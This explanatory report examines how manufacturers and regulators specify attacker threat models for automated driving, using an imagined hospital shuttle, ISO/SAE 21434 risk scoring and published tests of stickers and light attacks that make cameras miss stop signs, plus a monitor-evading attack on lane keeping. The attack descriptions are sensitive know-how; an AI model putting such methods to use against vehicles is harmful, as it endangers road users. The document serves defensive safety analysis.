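# Specifying adversarial threat models for automated driving and other safety-critical systems

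## What a threat model states and who has to choose one

A threat model describes the attacker engineers have in mind when they call a system secure, including what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend, and the limits of what they can do. Threat models matter for automated driving because an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, relies on machine-learning models to interpret the road, and a stranger can change the input to those models without touching the vehicle. Each manufacturer currently chooses which attacker to consider for its own vehicle and defends that choice before an approval authority. A standard could specify part of the threat model in advance.

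An imaginary driverless shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital. At one junction its camera must recognise a stop sign that someone may have put stickers on. The manufacturer says the shuttle's sign recognition is robust to attack.

### One shuttle, two attackers

That statement is neither true nor false until someone specifies the attacker, and tests on production cars show that a small difference between attackers can reverse the answer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used three published methods to compute stickers meant to hide a traffic sign from a detector. They could not see inside the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two publicly available detection models, which gave six designs for the stop sign. Two of their four car models could read stop signs. One displayed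 the stop sign to the driver despite all six designs. On the other, two designs each hid the sign in all three runs, and the other four never did.

Published success rates were a poor guide to which designs would work. One method had a reported success rate of 89.8% against models other than the one used to design it, but it failed on every car. One of the two designs that worked came from a method with a reported rate of 18.9%.

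Now suppose the shuttle's camera responds to the designs like the car that two of them fooled, and two people want to make the camera miss the sign.

| | One-shot attacker | Persistent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hide the stop sign from the camera | The same |
| Knowledge | Published methods and public detection models; nothing about the shuttle's software | The same |
| Access | The face of the sign | The face of the sign and a view of the junction |
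| Resources | Stickers from the method with the best published record | All six designs, and time to try each |
| Limits | A person can still read the sign | The same |
| Outcome | The camera recognises the sign | Two of the six designs hide it |

Both columns describe the same shuttle. The persistent attacker also has money for a few more prints and perhaps a day to watch whether the shuttle stops. The manufacturer's statement is correct for the one-shot attacker but wrong for the persistent one.

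These figures support the logical point better than they support any conclusion about a real shuttle. Wang and colleagues tested driver-assistance cars at 5 mph, in afternoon sun, on the roof of a parking structure. They counted an attack as successful if the sign failed to appear on the display, whether or not the car would have braked. Three runs is also a small sample. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row about one time in eight, so even the one-shot attacker's failure is weak evidence of safety.

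### The parts of the statement

The altered sign is an adversarial input, a digital or physical input that someone has deliberately shaped to make a machine-learning model err. Making one does not require mathematics. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial inputs. Attackers had made most of them by cropping, masking or blurring images. A teenager who uses black tape to fool the camera also makes an adversarial input.

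The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other features. For a vehicle, it helps to divide capabilities into access and resources and to list the attacker's limits separately.

The attacker's goal determines which error matters. An attacker may want to hide a real stop sign, or to make the camera detect one that isn't there so that the shuttle brakes in moving traffic. A design that treats every red octagon as a stop sign will do well against the first attack but badly against the second. A manufacturer that reports only tests with hidden signs gives no evidence of how well its design resists false ones.

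Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internals, and the definition Vassilev and colleagues give covers the training data, the architecture and any defences in place. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Both attackers in the table are black-box and transfer a design from one model to another. A white-box attacker could compute stickers directly against the shuttle's own model, without trial and error.

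How much knowledge to assume an attacker has is disputed, with good reasons on each side. Researchers assume a white-box attacker to find the worst case, and experience supports their caution. Vassilev and colleagues recount that the field has repeatedly published defences that held against weak attackers and then fell to stronger ones. One team circumvented 13 of them. But manufacturers keep their software closed, and the phishing case suggests that some real attackers use crude methods. A shuttle maker that had to withstand a white-box attacker might spend heavily to prevent an attack that never happens, while one that assumed only the teenager with tape might be badly unprepared for a more capable attacker.

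Access covers what an attacker can touch or change. Some attacks require control of the training data or source code, which for a shuttle would mean getting inside the manufacturer or one of its suppliers. Putting stickers on a road sign requires only a ladder. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, also notes that attacks using stickers on stop signs or paint on the road may need no access to the vehicle's internal systems.

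Resources include money, equipment, skill, time and, as the table shows, the number of attempts. Attacks on a single target can require very different resources. In their survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe one team that used a round mirror to throw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h. Another team used light-emitting diodes to exploit the way a camera scans an image line by line, producing stripes in the image that people at the roadside could not see. Anyone can buy the mirror, but the diode attack requires an understanding of the camera.

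The limits state what the attacker does not do, and without them no vehicle could pass. A person with a saw can remove the sign, leaving the camera nothing to recognise. The limit in the table, that a person can still read the sign, excludes this attack. It also fits the UN rules for automated driving of June 2026, which require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A human driver could also fail if the sign were missing, but not because of stickers that fool only the camera. For testing, engineers have to turn this limit into a perturbation set, an exact definition of the changes to an input that the attacker may make.

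### Accidents and attacks

Mud, snow and faded paint can also obscure a stop sign, and manufacturers already test for them. A band's promotional sticker could cover the same part of the sign as an attacker's sticker. Dede and colleagues nevertheless name unexpected situations and malicious actions separately when they call for systematic validation. Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial failures, such as ordinary inaccuracy, from their taxonomy.

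Accidents and attacks call for different estimates of risk. A manufacturer can estimate from driving data how often snow will cover a sign. Suppose that a pattern which blinds the shuttle's camera appears by chance on one sign in a million. As an accident, that is a small risk. But an attacker who finds the pattern will put it on a sign the shuttle must read on every trip. Test driving, however extensive, measures how often the pattern occurs by chance and gives little information about how hard it would be for an attacker to find.

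A driverless vehicle also has fewer chances to recover. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out that perception outputs feed directly into planning and control with limited or no human oversight, so an error about a sign can become an error in steering or braking. The drivers of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested could see the sign for themselves, but nobody in the shuttle is responsible for watching for signs.

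### Who states the threat model and who judges it

The manufacturer states the threat model. It knows the vehicle, the route and the software, and it can decide which attacks to take seriously using a risk assessment such as the one in ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity. It also pays for the defenses against every attacker it includes. A threat model that a manufacturer chooses and justifies for one product in this way is a case-by-case threat model.

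An approval authority judges the result through type approval, in which the manufacturer submits a vehicle type and may begin sales only once the authority has examined and approved it. In the European Union, the shuttle would come under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets type-approval procedures and technical specifications for the ADS of fully automated vehicles. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's guide, explains that countries applying UN Regulation No. 185, the draft UN rule on ADS, would recognize each other's approvals. The regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027.

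Mutual recognition relies heavily on the authority that examines the vehicle first. In January 2026, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Swiss representative asked whether the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they would apply only to authorities that grant one. So if the granting authority accepts a threat model that assumes a weak attacker, the receiving authority would not be required to have the expertise to notice.

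Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the rules and can sell it without this examination or any authority's prior approval. AUTOCRYPT notes that the UN regulation's companion, a global technical regulation that countries write into their own law, can operate through self-certification or national type approval. Under self-certification, nobody outside the company has to accept the threat model before the shuttle goes on sale. A shared definition of the attacker is therefore more useful, since outsiders would at least know what the declaration covers.

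Under the new UN rules for ADS, the manufacturer presents a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The safety case consists of claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. For the shuttle, a claim might be that it stops at the junction even when someone has altered the sign, and the evidence might be several hundred runs past signs with stickers on them. The threat model is a premise of the argument, so an authority can check every run and still approve an unsafe shuttle if it overlooks that all the stickers came from a one-shot attacker.

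Standards bodies and regulators could set a default threat model, which would apply unless the manufacturer justified a departure from it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group drafting the UN rules told the UN's vehicle-regulation forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A default threat model would have to fit that approach.

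### Three strengths of default

The weakest form of default is a threat catalogue, which lists the kinds of attack a manufacturer must consider but doesn't state how capable the attacker is. If one entry were "alteration of traffic signs", for example, the shuttle's manufacturer could no longer ignore stickers, and an authority could see at once if the safety case had left them out. But that entry covers both attackers in the table, so the manufacturer could satisfy the catalogue by considering only the one-shot attacker and recording a pass.

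A minimum attacker capability goes further by fixing the least that the manufacturer must assume the attacker knows, can reach, can spend and can change. For the shuttle, it might specify an attacker with the published methods, public detection models, a colour printer and twenty attempts at the roadside. Assuming a one-shot attacker would then not be enough, and the manufacturer would have to account for the persistent one. Each manufacturer would still design its own tests and argue for its own pass mark, so both could vary widely between manufacturers. Somebody would also have to justify the choice of twenty attempts, which may be too few for a city centre and more than a fenced hospital campus needs.

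The strongest form is a complete test with an acceptance criterion, the measured result that counts as passing. It would specify the signs, stickers, distances, light, speed and number of runs, and state, for example, that the shuttle must stop in every run. Results would be comparable between manufacturers, and the authority would have little left to interpret. But a manufacturer can train its camera on the stickers in the test, which become well known as soon as the test is published. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who urge designers to test their defences against attacks built specifically to defeat them, because passing a test against well-known attacks proves too little.

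A standard can specify the list of attacks, the attacker's minimum capability, or the whole test with its pass mark. Each step up this scale takes a decision away from the manufacturer and requires the standards body to know more about attackers, who can also read the standard. Which of the three could a driving standard specify?

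## Arguing a threat model for one vehicle

Before the shuttle's manufacturer can choose which attacker to model, it has to decide whether an altered stop sign is a problem for its safety engineers or its security engineers. The two teams follow different standards and rate different things, and only the security engineers routinely ask how hard an attack would be to carry out.

### Safety or security

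Suppose the shuttle's camera misreads three stop signs in the same way. One is splashed with mud, another has a name sprayed across it, and the third has stickers designed to fool the camera. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) compares how existing standards treat the weaknesses of the neural networks that vehicles use to perceive the road. The table applies the paper's descriptions and the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 to the three signs.

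| Standard | Subject | Mud | Graffiti | Crafted sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | No, since nothing in the vehicle is broken | No | No |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, including the limits of sensors and machine learning | Yes | Yes | The camera's weakness, but not the attacker |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of machine-learning components in vehicles | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a lack of robustness |
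| UL 4600 | Safety of autonomous products | Yes | Yes | Yes, with adversarial vulnerabilities named explicitly |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | No | Only if the sprayer meant to cause harm | Yes |

Of the five, only ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles* (2021), makes the answer depend on intent. It defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat scenario. Whoever sprayed a name on the sign acted deliberately, but wasn't trying to make a shuttle miss it. The camera fails in the same way whether or not that was the aim.

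Safety and security engineers each have a reason to leave the sticker on the road sign to the other team. Safety engineers can argue that somebody put it there on purpose. Security engineers can argue that ISO/SAE 21434 covers systems within the vehicle, and the sign is at the roadside. The security engineers' argument is less convincing, because the standard defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and the camera's sensitivity to stickers is a characteristic of a component inside the vehicle. The standard also requires manufacturers to set up communication between security and related disciplines, for example to exchange hazards and threat scenarios, but this helps only if one of the teams has recorded the sticker.

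The teams would also ask different questions about it. Safety engineers use the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, which rates how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in the situation (exposure) and whether a driver could control it. Security engineers use the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, which rates how feasible the attack is. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen et al., 2025) assigns accidental harm to HARA and intended harm to TARA. Under HARA, a sticker that has never appeared on the shuttle's route would score low on exposure, even if someone could easily put one there.

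Pavlitska and colleagues propose running the safety and security analyses side by side. Both start from the same definition of the system, a camera-based perception module. The safety analysis looks for malfunctions and ends in safety goals, while the security analysis looks for threats and ends in a decision on how to treat each risk. They tried the workflow on five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy computing demands, decisions that nobody can explain, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. The safety analysis alone would have underrated implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, which had a relatively low safety impact but posed a higher security risk because an attacker can provoke them.

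Pavlitska and colleagues' individual ratings are harder to rely on. They rated a sticker on another vehicle, which makes the network detect an empty road, as high impact and medium feasibility, because the attacker has to get close. The resulting risk was high, and they proposed to reduce it by training the network on such attacks. They rated the poisoning of training data as highly feasible because they considered injecting images easy. But if the manufacturer controls its own training data, poisoning it seems unlikely to be easier than putting a sticker on a car. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement and are not based on incident data or a panel of experts.

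Another approach is for safety and security specialists to work together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a hazard study in which such a team uses additional prompts about security. Under either approach, someone has to take responsibility for the sticker, and if the manufacturer treats it as an attack, the next step is a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

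### From the item to the claim

The steps of a TARA follow a fixed order. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) notes that ISO/SAE 21434 specifies what engineers must do but not how they should do it. UN Regulation No. 155 makes a vehicle-level risk assessment a condition of type approval and lists threats that every manufacturer must consider.

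The team begins by defining the item, the set of components that performs one function of the vehicle. In the shuttle, the function is to recognise a stop sign and stop, and the item includes the camera, neural network, planning software and brakes. The team draws a boundary around these parts, sketches how they connect and records its assumptions. The sign lies outside the boundary, so unless the team also describes the roadside as part of the item's environment, the later steps will not account for the sticker on the sign.

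The team next lists the assets, or things worth protecting, and the property of each that matters, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. The shuttle's reading of the sign is an asset whose integrity matters. For each asset, the team writes damage scenarios, which describe the harm to road users if that property is lost. In this case, the shuttle enters the junction without stopping and hits a cyclist.

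A threat scenario then states how the asset could be compromised. Here, someone alters the sign so that the camera misreads it. The scenario should leave the technique open. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) makes this point about attacks on electronic components, and it applies equally to signs. A scenario worded as "adversarial stickers" would exclude the sunlight and flickering-diode attacks that Gupta and Passerone describe.

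The attacker's techniques belong in the threat model's attack paths. In one path for the shuttle, a persistent attacker tries one sticker design after another until the shuttle fails to stop. Analysts can find paths by working backwards from the attacker's goal or forwards from known weaknesses. According to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues, 2022), many methods list threats in isolation and so miss the routes that lead from a vehicle's interfaces to its assets.

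The team now rates the impact of each damage scenario from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. It also rates the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high. The manufacturer chooses a table or formula to combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility rating among them.

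Finally, the manufacturer decides how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk, for example by keeping the shuttle away from the junction, or it can reduce the risk, share it with another party or retain it. To reduce the risk, the manufacturer sets a cybersecurity goal that engineers must meet. If it shares or retains the risk, it writes a cybersecurity claim, a statement about the risk that can include the reason for accepting it. The shuttle's manufacturer might claim that nobody could design a working sticker without the camera's confidential software. If the approval authority accepts that claim, the manufacturer does not have to defend against the sticker.

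Analysts can also exclude attacks before anyone writes a claim. Benyahya and colleagues used a software tool to analyse the driving computer of a highly automated vehicle. The tool produced 550 threats, which the team filtered and grouped into 40 threat scenarios. Many of the threats were duplicates, but the team also omitted those that existing security controls could adequately mitigate. A risk assessment is supposed to establish whether a control is adequate, and a reader who sees only the 40 scenarios can't check that judgement.

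### Three ways to rate feasibility

ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating feasibility. They can give very different answers for the same sticker.

The simplest method uses only the attack vector, which is roughly the distance from which the attacker can work. An attack over a wide network rates high, one from an adjacent network medium, one requiring local access low, and one requiring physical access very low. This reasoning suits computers, where a remote attacker can reach thousands of machines at once, but it is a poor fit for road signs. The person with the stickers touches the sign but never the vehicle, and may have left before the shuttle arrives. An analyst who calls this physical access must rate it very low, while one who treats it as an attack from nearby could call it adjacent and rate it medium.

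Another method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which IT security teams use to grade software flaws. It multiplies four numbers:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs and U for whether a user has to act. Larger values mean an easier attack. For physical access V is 0.20, and Breier and Hou calculate that even with the other three at their maximum, E reaches only 0.91, which rates very low, as does anything up to 1.05. Changing the attack vector to "adjacent" raises the maximum to 2.84.

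So both methods base the rating on the word "physical", without considering the camera itself. In the standard's example risk table, a very low feasibility gives a risk value of 2 even if the impact is severe. This conflicts with the views of researchers who study such attacks. The ITS-Irvine policy brief *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* identifies physical attacks that need no access to the vehicle's internal systems as the most critical and practical threats to its perception.

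The remaining method, attack potential, adds up points for five things an attack requires: time to prepare and carry it out, expertise, knowledge of the item, a window of opportunity and equipment. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, the evaluation method behind the Common Criteria for certifying IT products. A higher total means a harder attack and so lower feasibility. In the example values that Breier and Hou reproduce from the standard, a total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low. Analysts can use this method to distinguish an easy physical attack from a difficult one, but only if their assumptions about the attacker are right.

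### The stop sign scored twice

Suppose two analysts score a sticker attack on the shuttle's stop sign. One assumes that an outsider can make a working sticker with public information and a week of preparation. The other assumes that it takes confidential details of the camera's software and a month of preparation. They agree on everything else: the attacker needs to be proficient but not an expert, has moderate opportunity to reach the sign unnoticed, and uses an ordinary computer and printer.

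| Factor | Outsider | Points | Attacker with confidential knowledge | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week | 1 | Up to a month | 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 3 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public | 0 | Confidential | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate | 4 | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8** | | **18** |
| **Feasibility** | | **High** | | **Medium** |

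With the same camera and sign, changing the assumption about the attacker's knowledge is enough to change the rating. An attacker with public knowledge who takes a month scores 11, which still rates as high, while one who needs confidential knowledge but only a week scores 15, which rates as medium. If the manufacturer rates the impact as major, the values in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) give a risk of 4 for the first attacker and 3 for the second. A company that acts only on risks of 4 and above would defend against the sticker in the first case and write a claim in the second.

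The result doesn't depend much on the exact point values. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting give 0 points for a week and 1 for a month. With those values the totals would be 7 and 15, again high and medium. They also describe HEAVENS, an older automotive scheme that ignores elapsed time and gives each of the other factors 0 to 3 points. Under HEAVENS the two attackers score 3 and 5, which they also translate as high and medium.

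Other assumptions can lower the rating further. If the second analyst decides that the attacker must be an expert, the total rises from 18 to 21 and feasibility falls to low. If preparation instead takes slightly more than a month, the points for time rise from 4 to 17, which brings the total to 31 and the rating to very low.

A strong attacker therefore means something different in a TARA than in research on adversarial inputs. Researchers are being cautious when they assume a white-box attacker, but an analyst who writes that an attack requires inside knowledge of the model makes the vehicle look safer. Because both can describe their attacker as highly capable, an authority that doesn't notice the difference may mistake the analyst's claim for caution.

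A claim that the attack requires confidential knowledge needs evidence, and it is false for one of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested. A manufacturer could still show that stickers computed on public models fail on its own camera, but it would need many more than three runs.

A new method can also remove an attack's need for inside knowledge. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) studies attacks on a simulated vehicle's lane-keeping system. Earlier attacks of this kind fed the system false position readings and avoided detection by using confidential details of the vehicle's dynamics and monitoring. The new attack instead learned what normal readings look like from recorded traffic on the vehicle's internal network. It pushed the vehicle 1.25 metres sideways, when 0.9 metres was enough to leave the lane, and none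 of seven monitors raised an alarm more than 2.4% of the time. It did about as much harm as the attack that used confidential details but needed 13 fewer points, which raised its feasibility rating from low to high. Unlike the person with the stickers, this attacker has to reach the vehicle's network, but any rating that depends on secrecy could change in the same way.

Based on similar cases, Breier and Hou recommend scoring an attack for someone who repeats it rather than for the first attacker, and treating knowledge as public unless evidence shows otherwise, because vehicles stay on the road for more than a decade. The first person to attack a component may need months, while a follower needs only the published instructions and the same equipment. In one of their examples, a fault attack on a component's start-up check scores 27 for the first attacker, which means very low feasibility,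 and 11 for a follower who owns the vehicle or buys the part, which means high feasibility.

The standard suggests using the most feasible path, which offers some protection against a convenient assumption. An analyst who lists both the outsider's path and the path that needs confidential knowledge will arrive at a rating of high. The analysis can give the lower rating only if it omits the outsider's path, so an authority should look for missing paths before it checks any arithmetic.

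### How far analysts differ

Honest analysts also disagree. Benyahya and colleagues count six of the seven steps in a TARA as dependent on expert opinion. Breier and Hou cite work by Greiner and colleagues, who found that scoring by attack potential gave inconsistent results and that analysts interpreted the window of opportunity very differently. For an attack on a road sign, one analyst might assign 0 points for an unlimited window because the sign is accessible at any hour. Another might assign 10 points for a difficult window because the attacker has to avoid witnesses at a busy junction.

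Measurements of disagreement come from neighbouring fields. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls on a four-level scale. They agreed exactly on 60% of the controls and were within one level of each other on 96.7%. The paper presents this as reassuring, and it may be for comparing broad patterns, but in a TARA the two attackers at the stop sign are only one level apart.

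Eight raters did much better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol. Pairs of raters placed threats in the same severity band about 92% of the time. They had practised on two examples and shared a set of scoring rules, and the questionnaire specified which system architecture to assume for each threat. The shuttle's analysts usually have to settle such matters themselves. Pooling opinions also seems to help. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked attacks by difficulty. Individuals disagreed, but the averages of different groups were very similar.

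These results suggest that analysts would agree more often about the shuttle if somebody fixed the architecture and the scoring rules first, but they could still all be wrong. Eight people who assume that a sticker attack requires confidential knowledge will agree on a medium rating, even if the stickers work without that knowledge.

Benyahya and colleagues try to make this uncertainty visible by adding an objectivity index to each assessment. The experts score themselves from 0 to 1 on four criteria, which are their certainty, review by other experts, use of measurements and impartiality, and the index is the average. Recording these criteria is useful, but a team that is confident and wrong would raise its own score.

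Better evidence about attacks would leave less to opinion. *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) reviews more than 170 papers and rates attacks by exposure and severity, so a manufacturer can start from more attacks than its own team would recall. It also finds a critical need for more realistic evaluations and for more work on whole systems and on whether attacks transfer between models. An analyst needs that information to score the stop sign. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), the report behind the ITS-Irvine brief, aims to replace judgement with a quantitative assessment of physical attacks.

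### Where the argument goes wrong

Some errors concern what the team analyses more than how it scores. One is to model a simpler vehicle than the one the company builds. For example, the shuttle's diagram might show a map of every stop sign as a backup for the camera, while the real software consults the map only when the camera reports low confidence. The map would then be no help against a sticker that makes the camera report a wrong result with high confidence, and no one could tell this from the diagram.

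A simple diagram is reasonable at the design stage, when little else exists, but the team has to revisit it once there is a vehicle. Breier and Hou looked at ten published attacks on automotive components and found that seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked a cryptographic computation. A design diagram will probably show the encryption but is less likely to show a debugging port that the factory left open, so Breier and Hou call for checking every such interface on the production version of each component. That is a lot of checking, since a vehicle has around 140 to 200 electronic control units, according to Ebrahimi and colleagues.

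A supplier may develop a camera before it knows which vehicles will use it, and ISO/SAE allows it to work from assumed cybersecurity requirements. The supplier might assume that the vehicle will compare the camera's output with a map, while the shuttle's manufacturer might assume that the supplier has tested the camera against stickers. Both assumptions are plausible, but it may be that nobody has run the sticker test. The standard provides for an agreement that divides security work between customer and supplier, but this helps only if the agreement includes the sticker test and specifies who will run it.

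Suppliers may also use a different scoring scheme. Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies against ISO/SAE 21434, often saw organisations use HEAVENS. They compared it with attack potential across all 256 combinations of the four factors the schemes share. The ratings matched in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level, and most differences were on the cautious side. But to make the comparison, they set elapsed time to half the sum of the other factors. This leaves out attacks that need great expertise but little time, or the reverse, so the schemes may differ more in practice.

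The most serious fault is to exclude an attack without evidence. Breier and Hou point out that giving an attack a very low rating amounts to claiming strong resistance, whether or not anyone has checked it. For hardware attacks, they propose deciding in advance how much support each claim needs. A recorded argument is enough for minor consequences, but more serious ones need a documented evaluation. If a successful attack could spread to other vehicles or defeat a control on which others depend, they require test results, and until those exist the team can't lower the rating on the grounds that the attack is difficult. A description of the defences doesn't count, because it shows only that protection exists, not how well it works.

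A similar rule would suit the sticker, since one design could work on every shuttle with the same camera. The evidence for an attack also varies in strength. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels, from theoretical research unrelated to driving to a weakness that someone has exploited in practice. A manufacturer could reasonably dismiss an attack at the lowest level in a paragraph, but would need far more to dismiss one that researchers have carried out on production cars.

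The manufacturer may argue for excluding stickers from the threat model because a person who wants the shuttle to miss the sign could simply saw it off. Breier and Hou formalize this kind of argument by saying that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and demands no more of the attacker on any of the five factors. Sawing off the sign takes less time and expertise than computing a sticker, and no more knowledge, so it appears to dominate.

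But the five factors leave out how long the attack goes unnoticed. Drivers will notice a missing sign and the city will replace it, but a sticker that leaves the sign readable to people may stay up for weeks. ud din and Ahmed found the same omission when rating attacks on a vehicle's internal network. Their attack received the same maximum risk value as four conventional ones, even though the monitors in their tests raised alarms 66% to 100% of the time for conventional attacks and almost never for theirs. They propose adding measured detection to the risk calculation. For the shuttle, that would mean asking how soon somebody would report the sign.

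### What the argument does well

Despite these faults, a manufacturer that argues its own case can account for details that no general rule would anticipate. The shuttle runs on one route, so the company could record every stop sign along it and have the vehicle stop at those places whatever the camera detects. That would be much harder for a robotaxi that covers a whole city and its roadworks. The same sticker should therefore be treated differently for each vehicle, and the company that designed the vehicle is best placed to explain why.

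A product-specific analysis also helps the company decide which defenses to pay for first. If an open debugging port and an elaborate measurement of power consumption would both reveal the same secret key, Breier and Hou advise closing the port first and then reassessing the harder attack. The analysis can also account for whether each shuttle has its own key or the whole fleet shares one. Extracting a shared key takes the attacker the same work but exposes every shuttle. An outsider writing a rule for all vehicles wouldn't know which kind of key the shuttle has.

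A company can revise its analysis as quickly as attacks change. Breier and Hou would reopen a decision when the architecture changes, when the company considers a new kind of attacker or when somebody publishes an attack on a similar component. The shuttle's manufacturer could rescore the stop sign the week a new sticker method appears, without waiting for a committee to amend a standard. This helps only if somebody at the company watches for such publications. ISO/SAE 21434 requires this in general terms, through continual monitoring.

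A properly documented TARA gives an outsider something specific to dispute. An examiner who doubts the score of 18 can ask for evidence that a working sticker requires confidential knowledge, without rejecting the whole safety case. If the manufacturer has none, the examiner can remove the 7 points given for that requirement, which lowers the score to 11 and raises the attack's rating from medium to high.

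## What attacks on driving systems have achieved

In nearly a decade of experiments, researchers have made camera systems miss signs and laser sensors detect obstacles that weren't there. But most of them assumed an attacker with inside knowledge, and most measured only the output of a single model, so the number of papers is little evidence of what a stranger at the roadside could do.

### The early altered signs

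In 2017 one team argued that adversarial inputs to the object detectors in autonomous vehicles were no cause for worry. The next year, two other teams fooled such detectors with altered physical objects. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) trace the field from that dispute through 53 papers. Of the attacks they catalogued, about 63% changed something in the vehicle's surroundings, 28% interfered with a sensor directly, and 11% required access to software or training data; a few fell into more than one group. Two-thirds assumed a white-box attacker, and only 9% a black-box one. Only a quarter of the papers, and 7% of those on camera-based object detection, tested how the vehicle behaved.

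Shen and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector and ran them in a simulator at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in varied light and weather. All three worked well against the detector alone, and one hid the sign in more than 90% of camera frames within 10 metres. But that attack made the simulated vehicle run the stop sign only at 10 mph, and the other two never did.

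The attacks failed because of tracking, in which software keeps a record of an object for a while after the detector loses it. The detector picked up the sign from a distance, before the stickers took effect, and the vehicle was still set to stop when the detector lost the sign at close range. At 10 mph the sign stayed hidden for more frames, and the software eventually dropped it. A hospital shuttle that approaches a junction slowly may therefore be easier to fool in this way than a car at 30 mph, even though slow driving usually makes a vehicle safer. The simulated vehicle used a research pipeline with recommended tracking settings, so a commercial system could drop the sign after fewer or more frames.

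### An object beside the road

Tests on production cars give a better idea of what an outsider can do. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, even though the attackers knew nothing about the car's software. The paper presents this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind.

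Other cars were not necessarily as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design, including speed-limit signs as well as the stop signs at the shuttle's junction. Only the two stop-sign designs worked, a success rate of 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models other than the ones used to design the attacks. No design hid a speed-limit sign from any of the three cars that could read one, including the car that failed to detect the stop signs.

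Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the attacks' failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection throughout the approach, because the car remembers a sign after detecting it once.

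Their results suggest that memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that recognised the stop sign despite all six designs had no such memory, while the car that two designs fooled did. Memory may explain why the speed-limit signs were so hard to hide, but something else, perhaps the detector or its training, protected the first car against the stop-sign attacks, and an outsider can't tell which. A manufacturer that cites memory as a defence should therefore have to show that it works against the attack in question.

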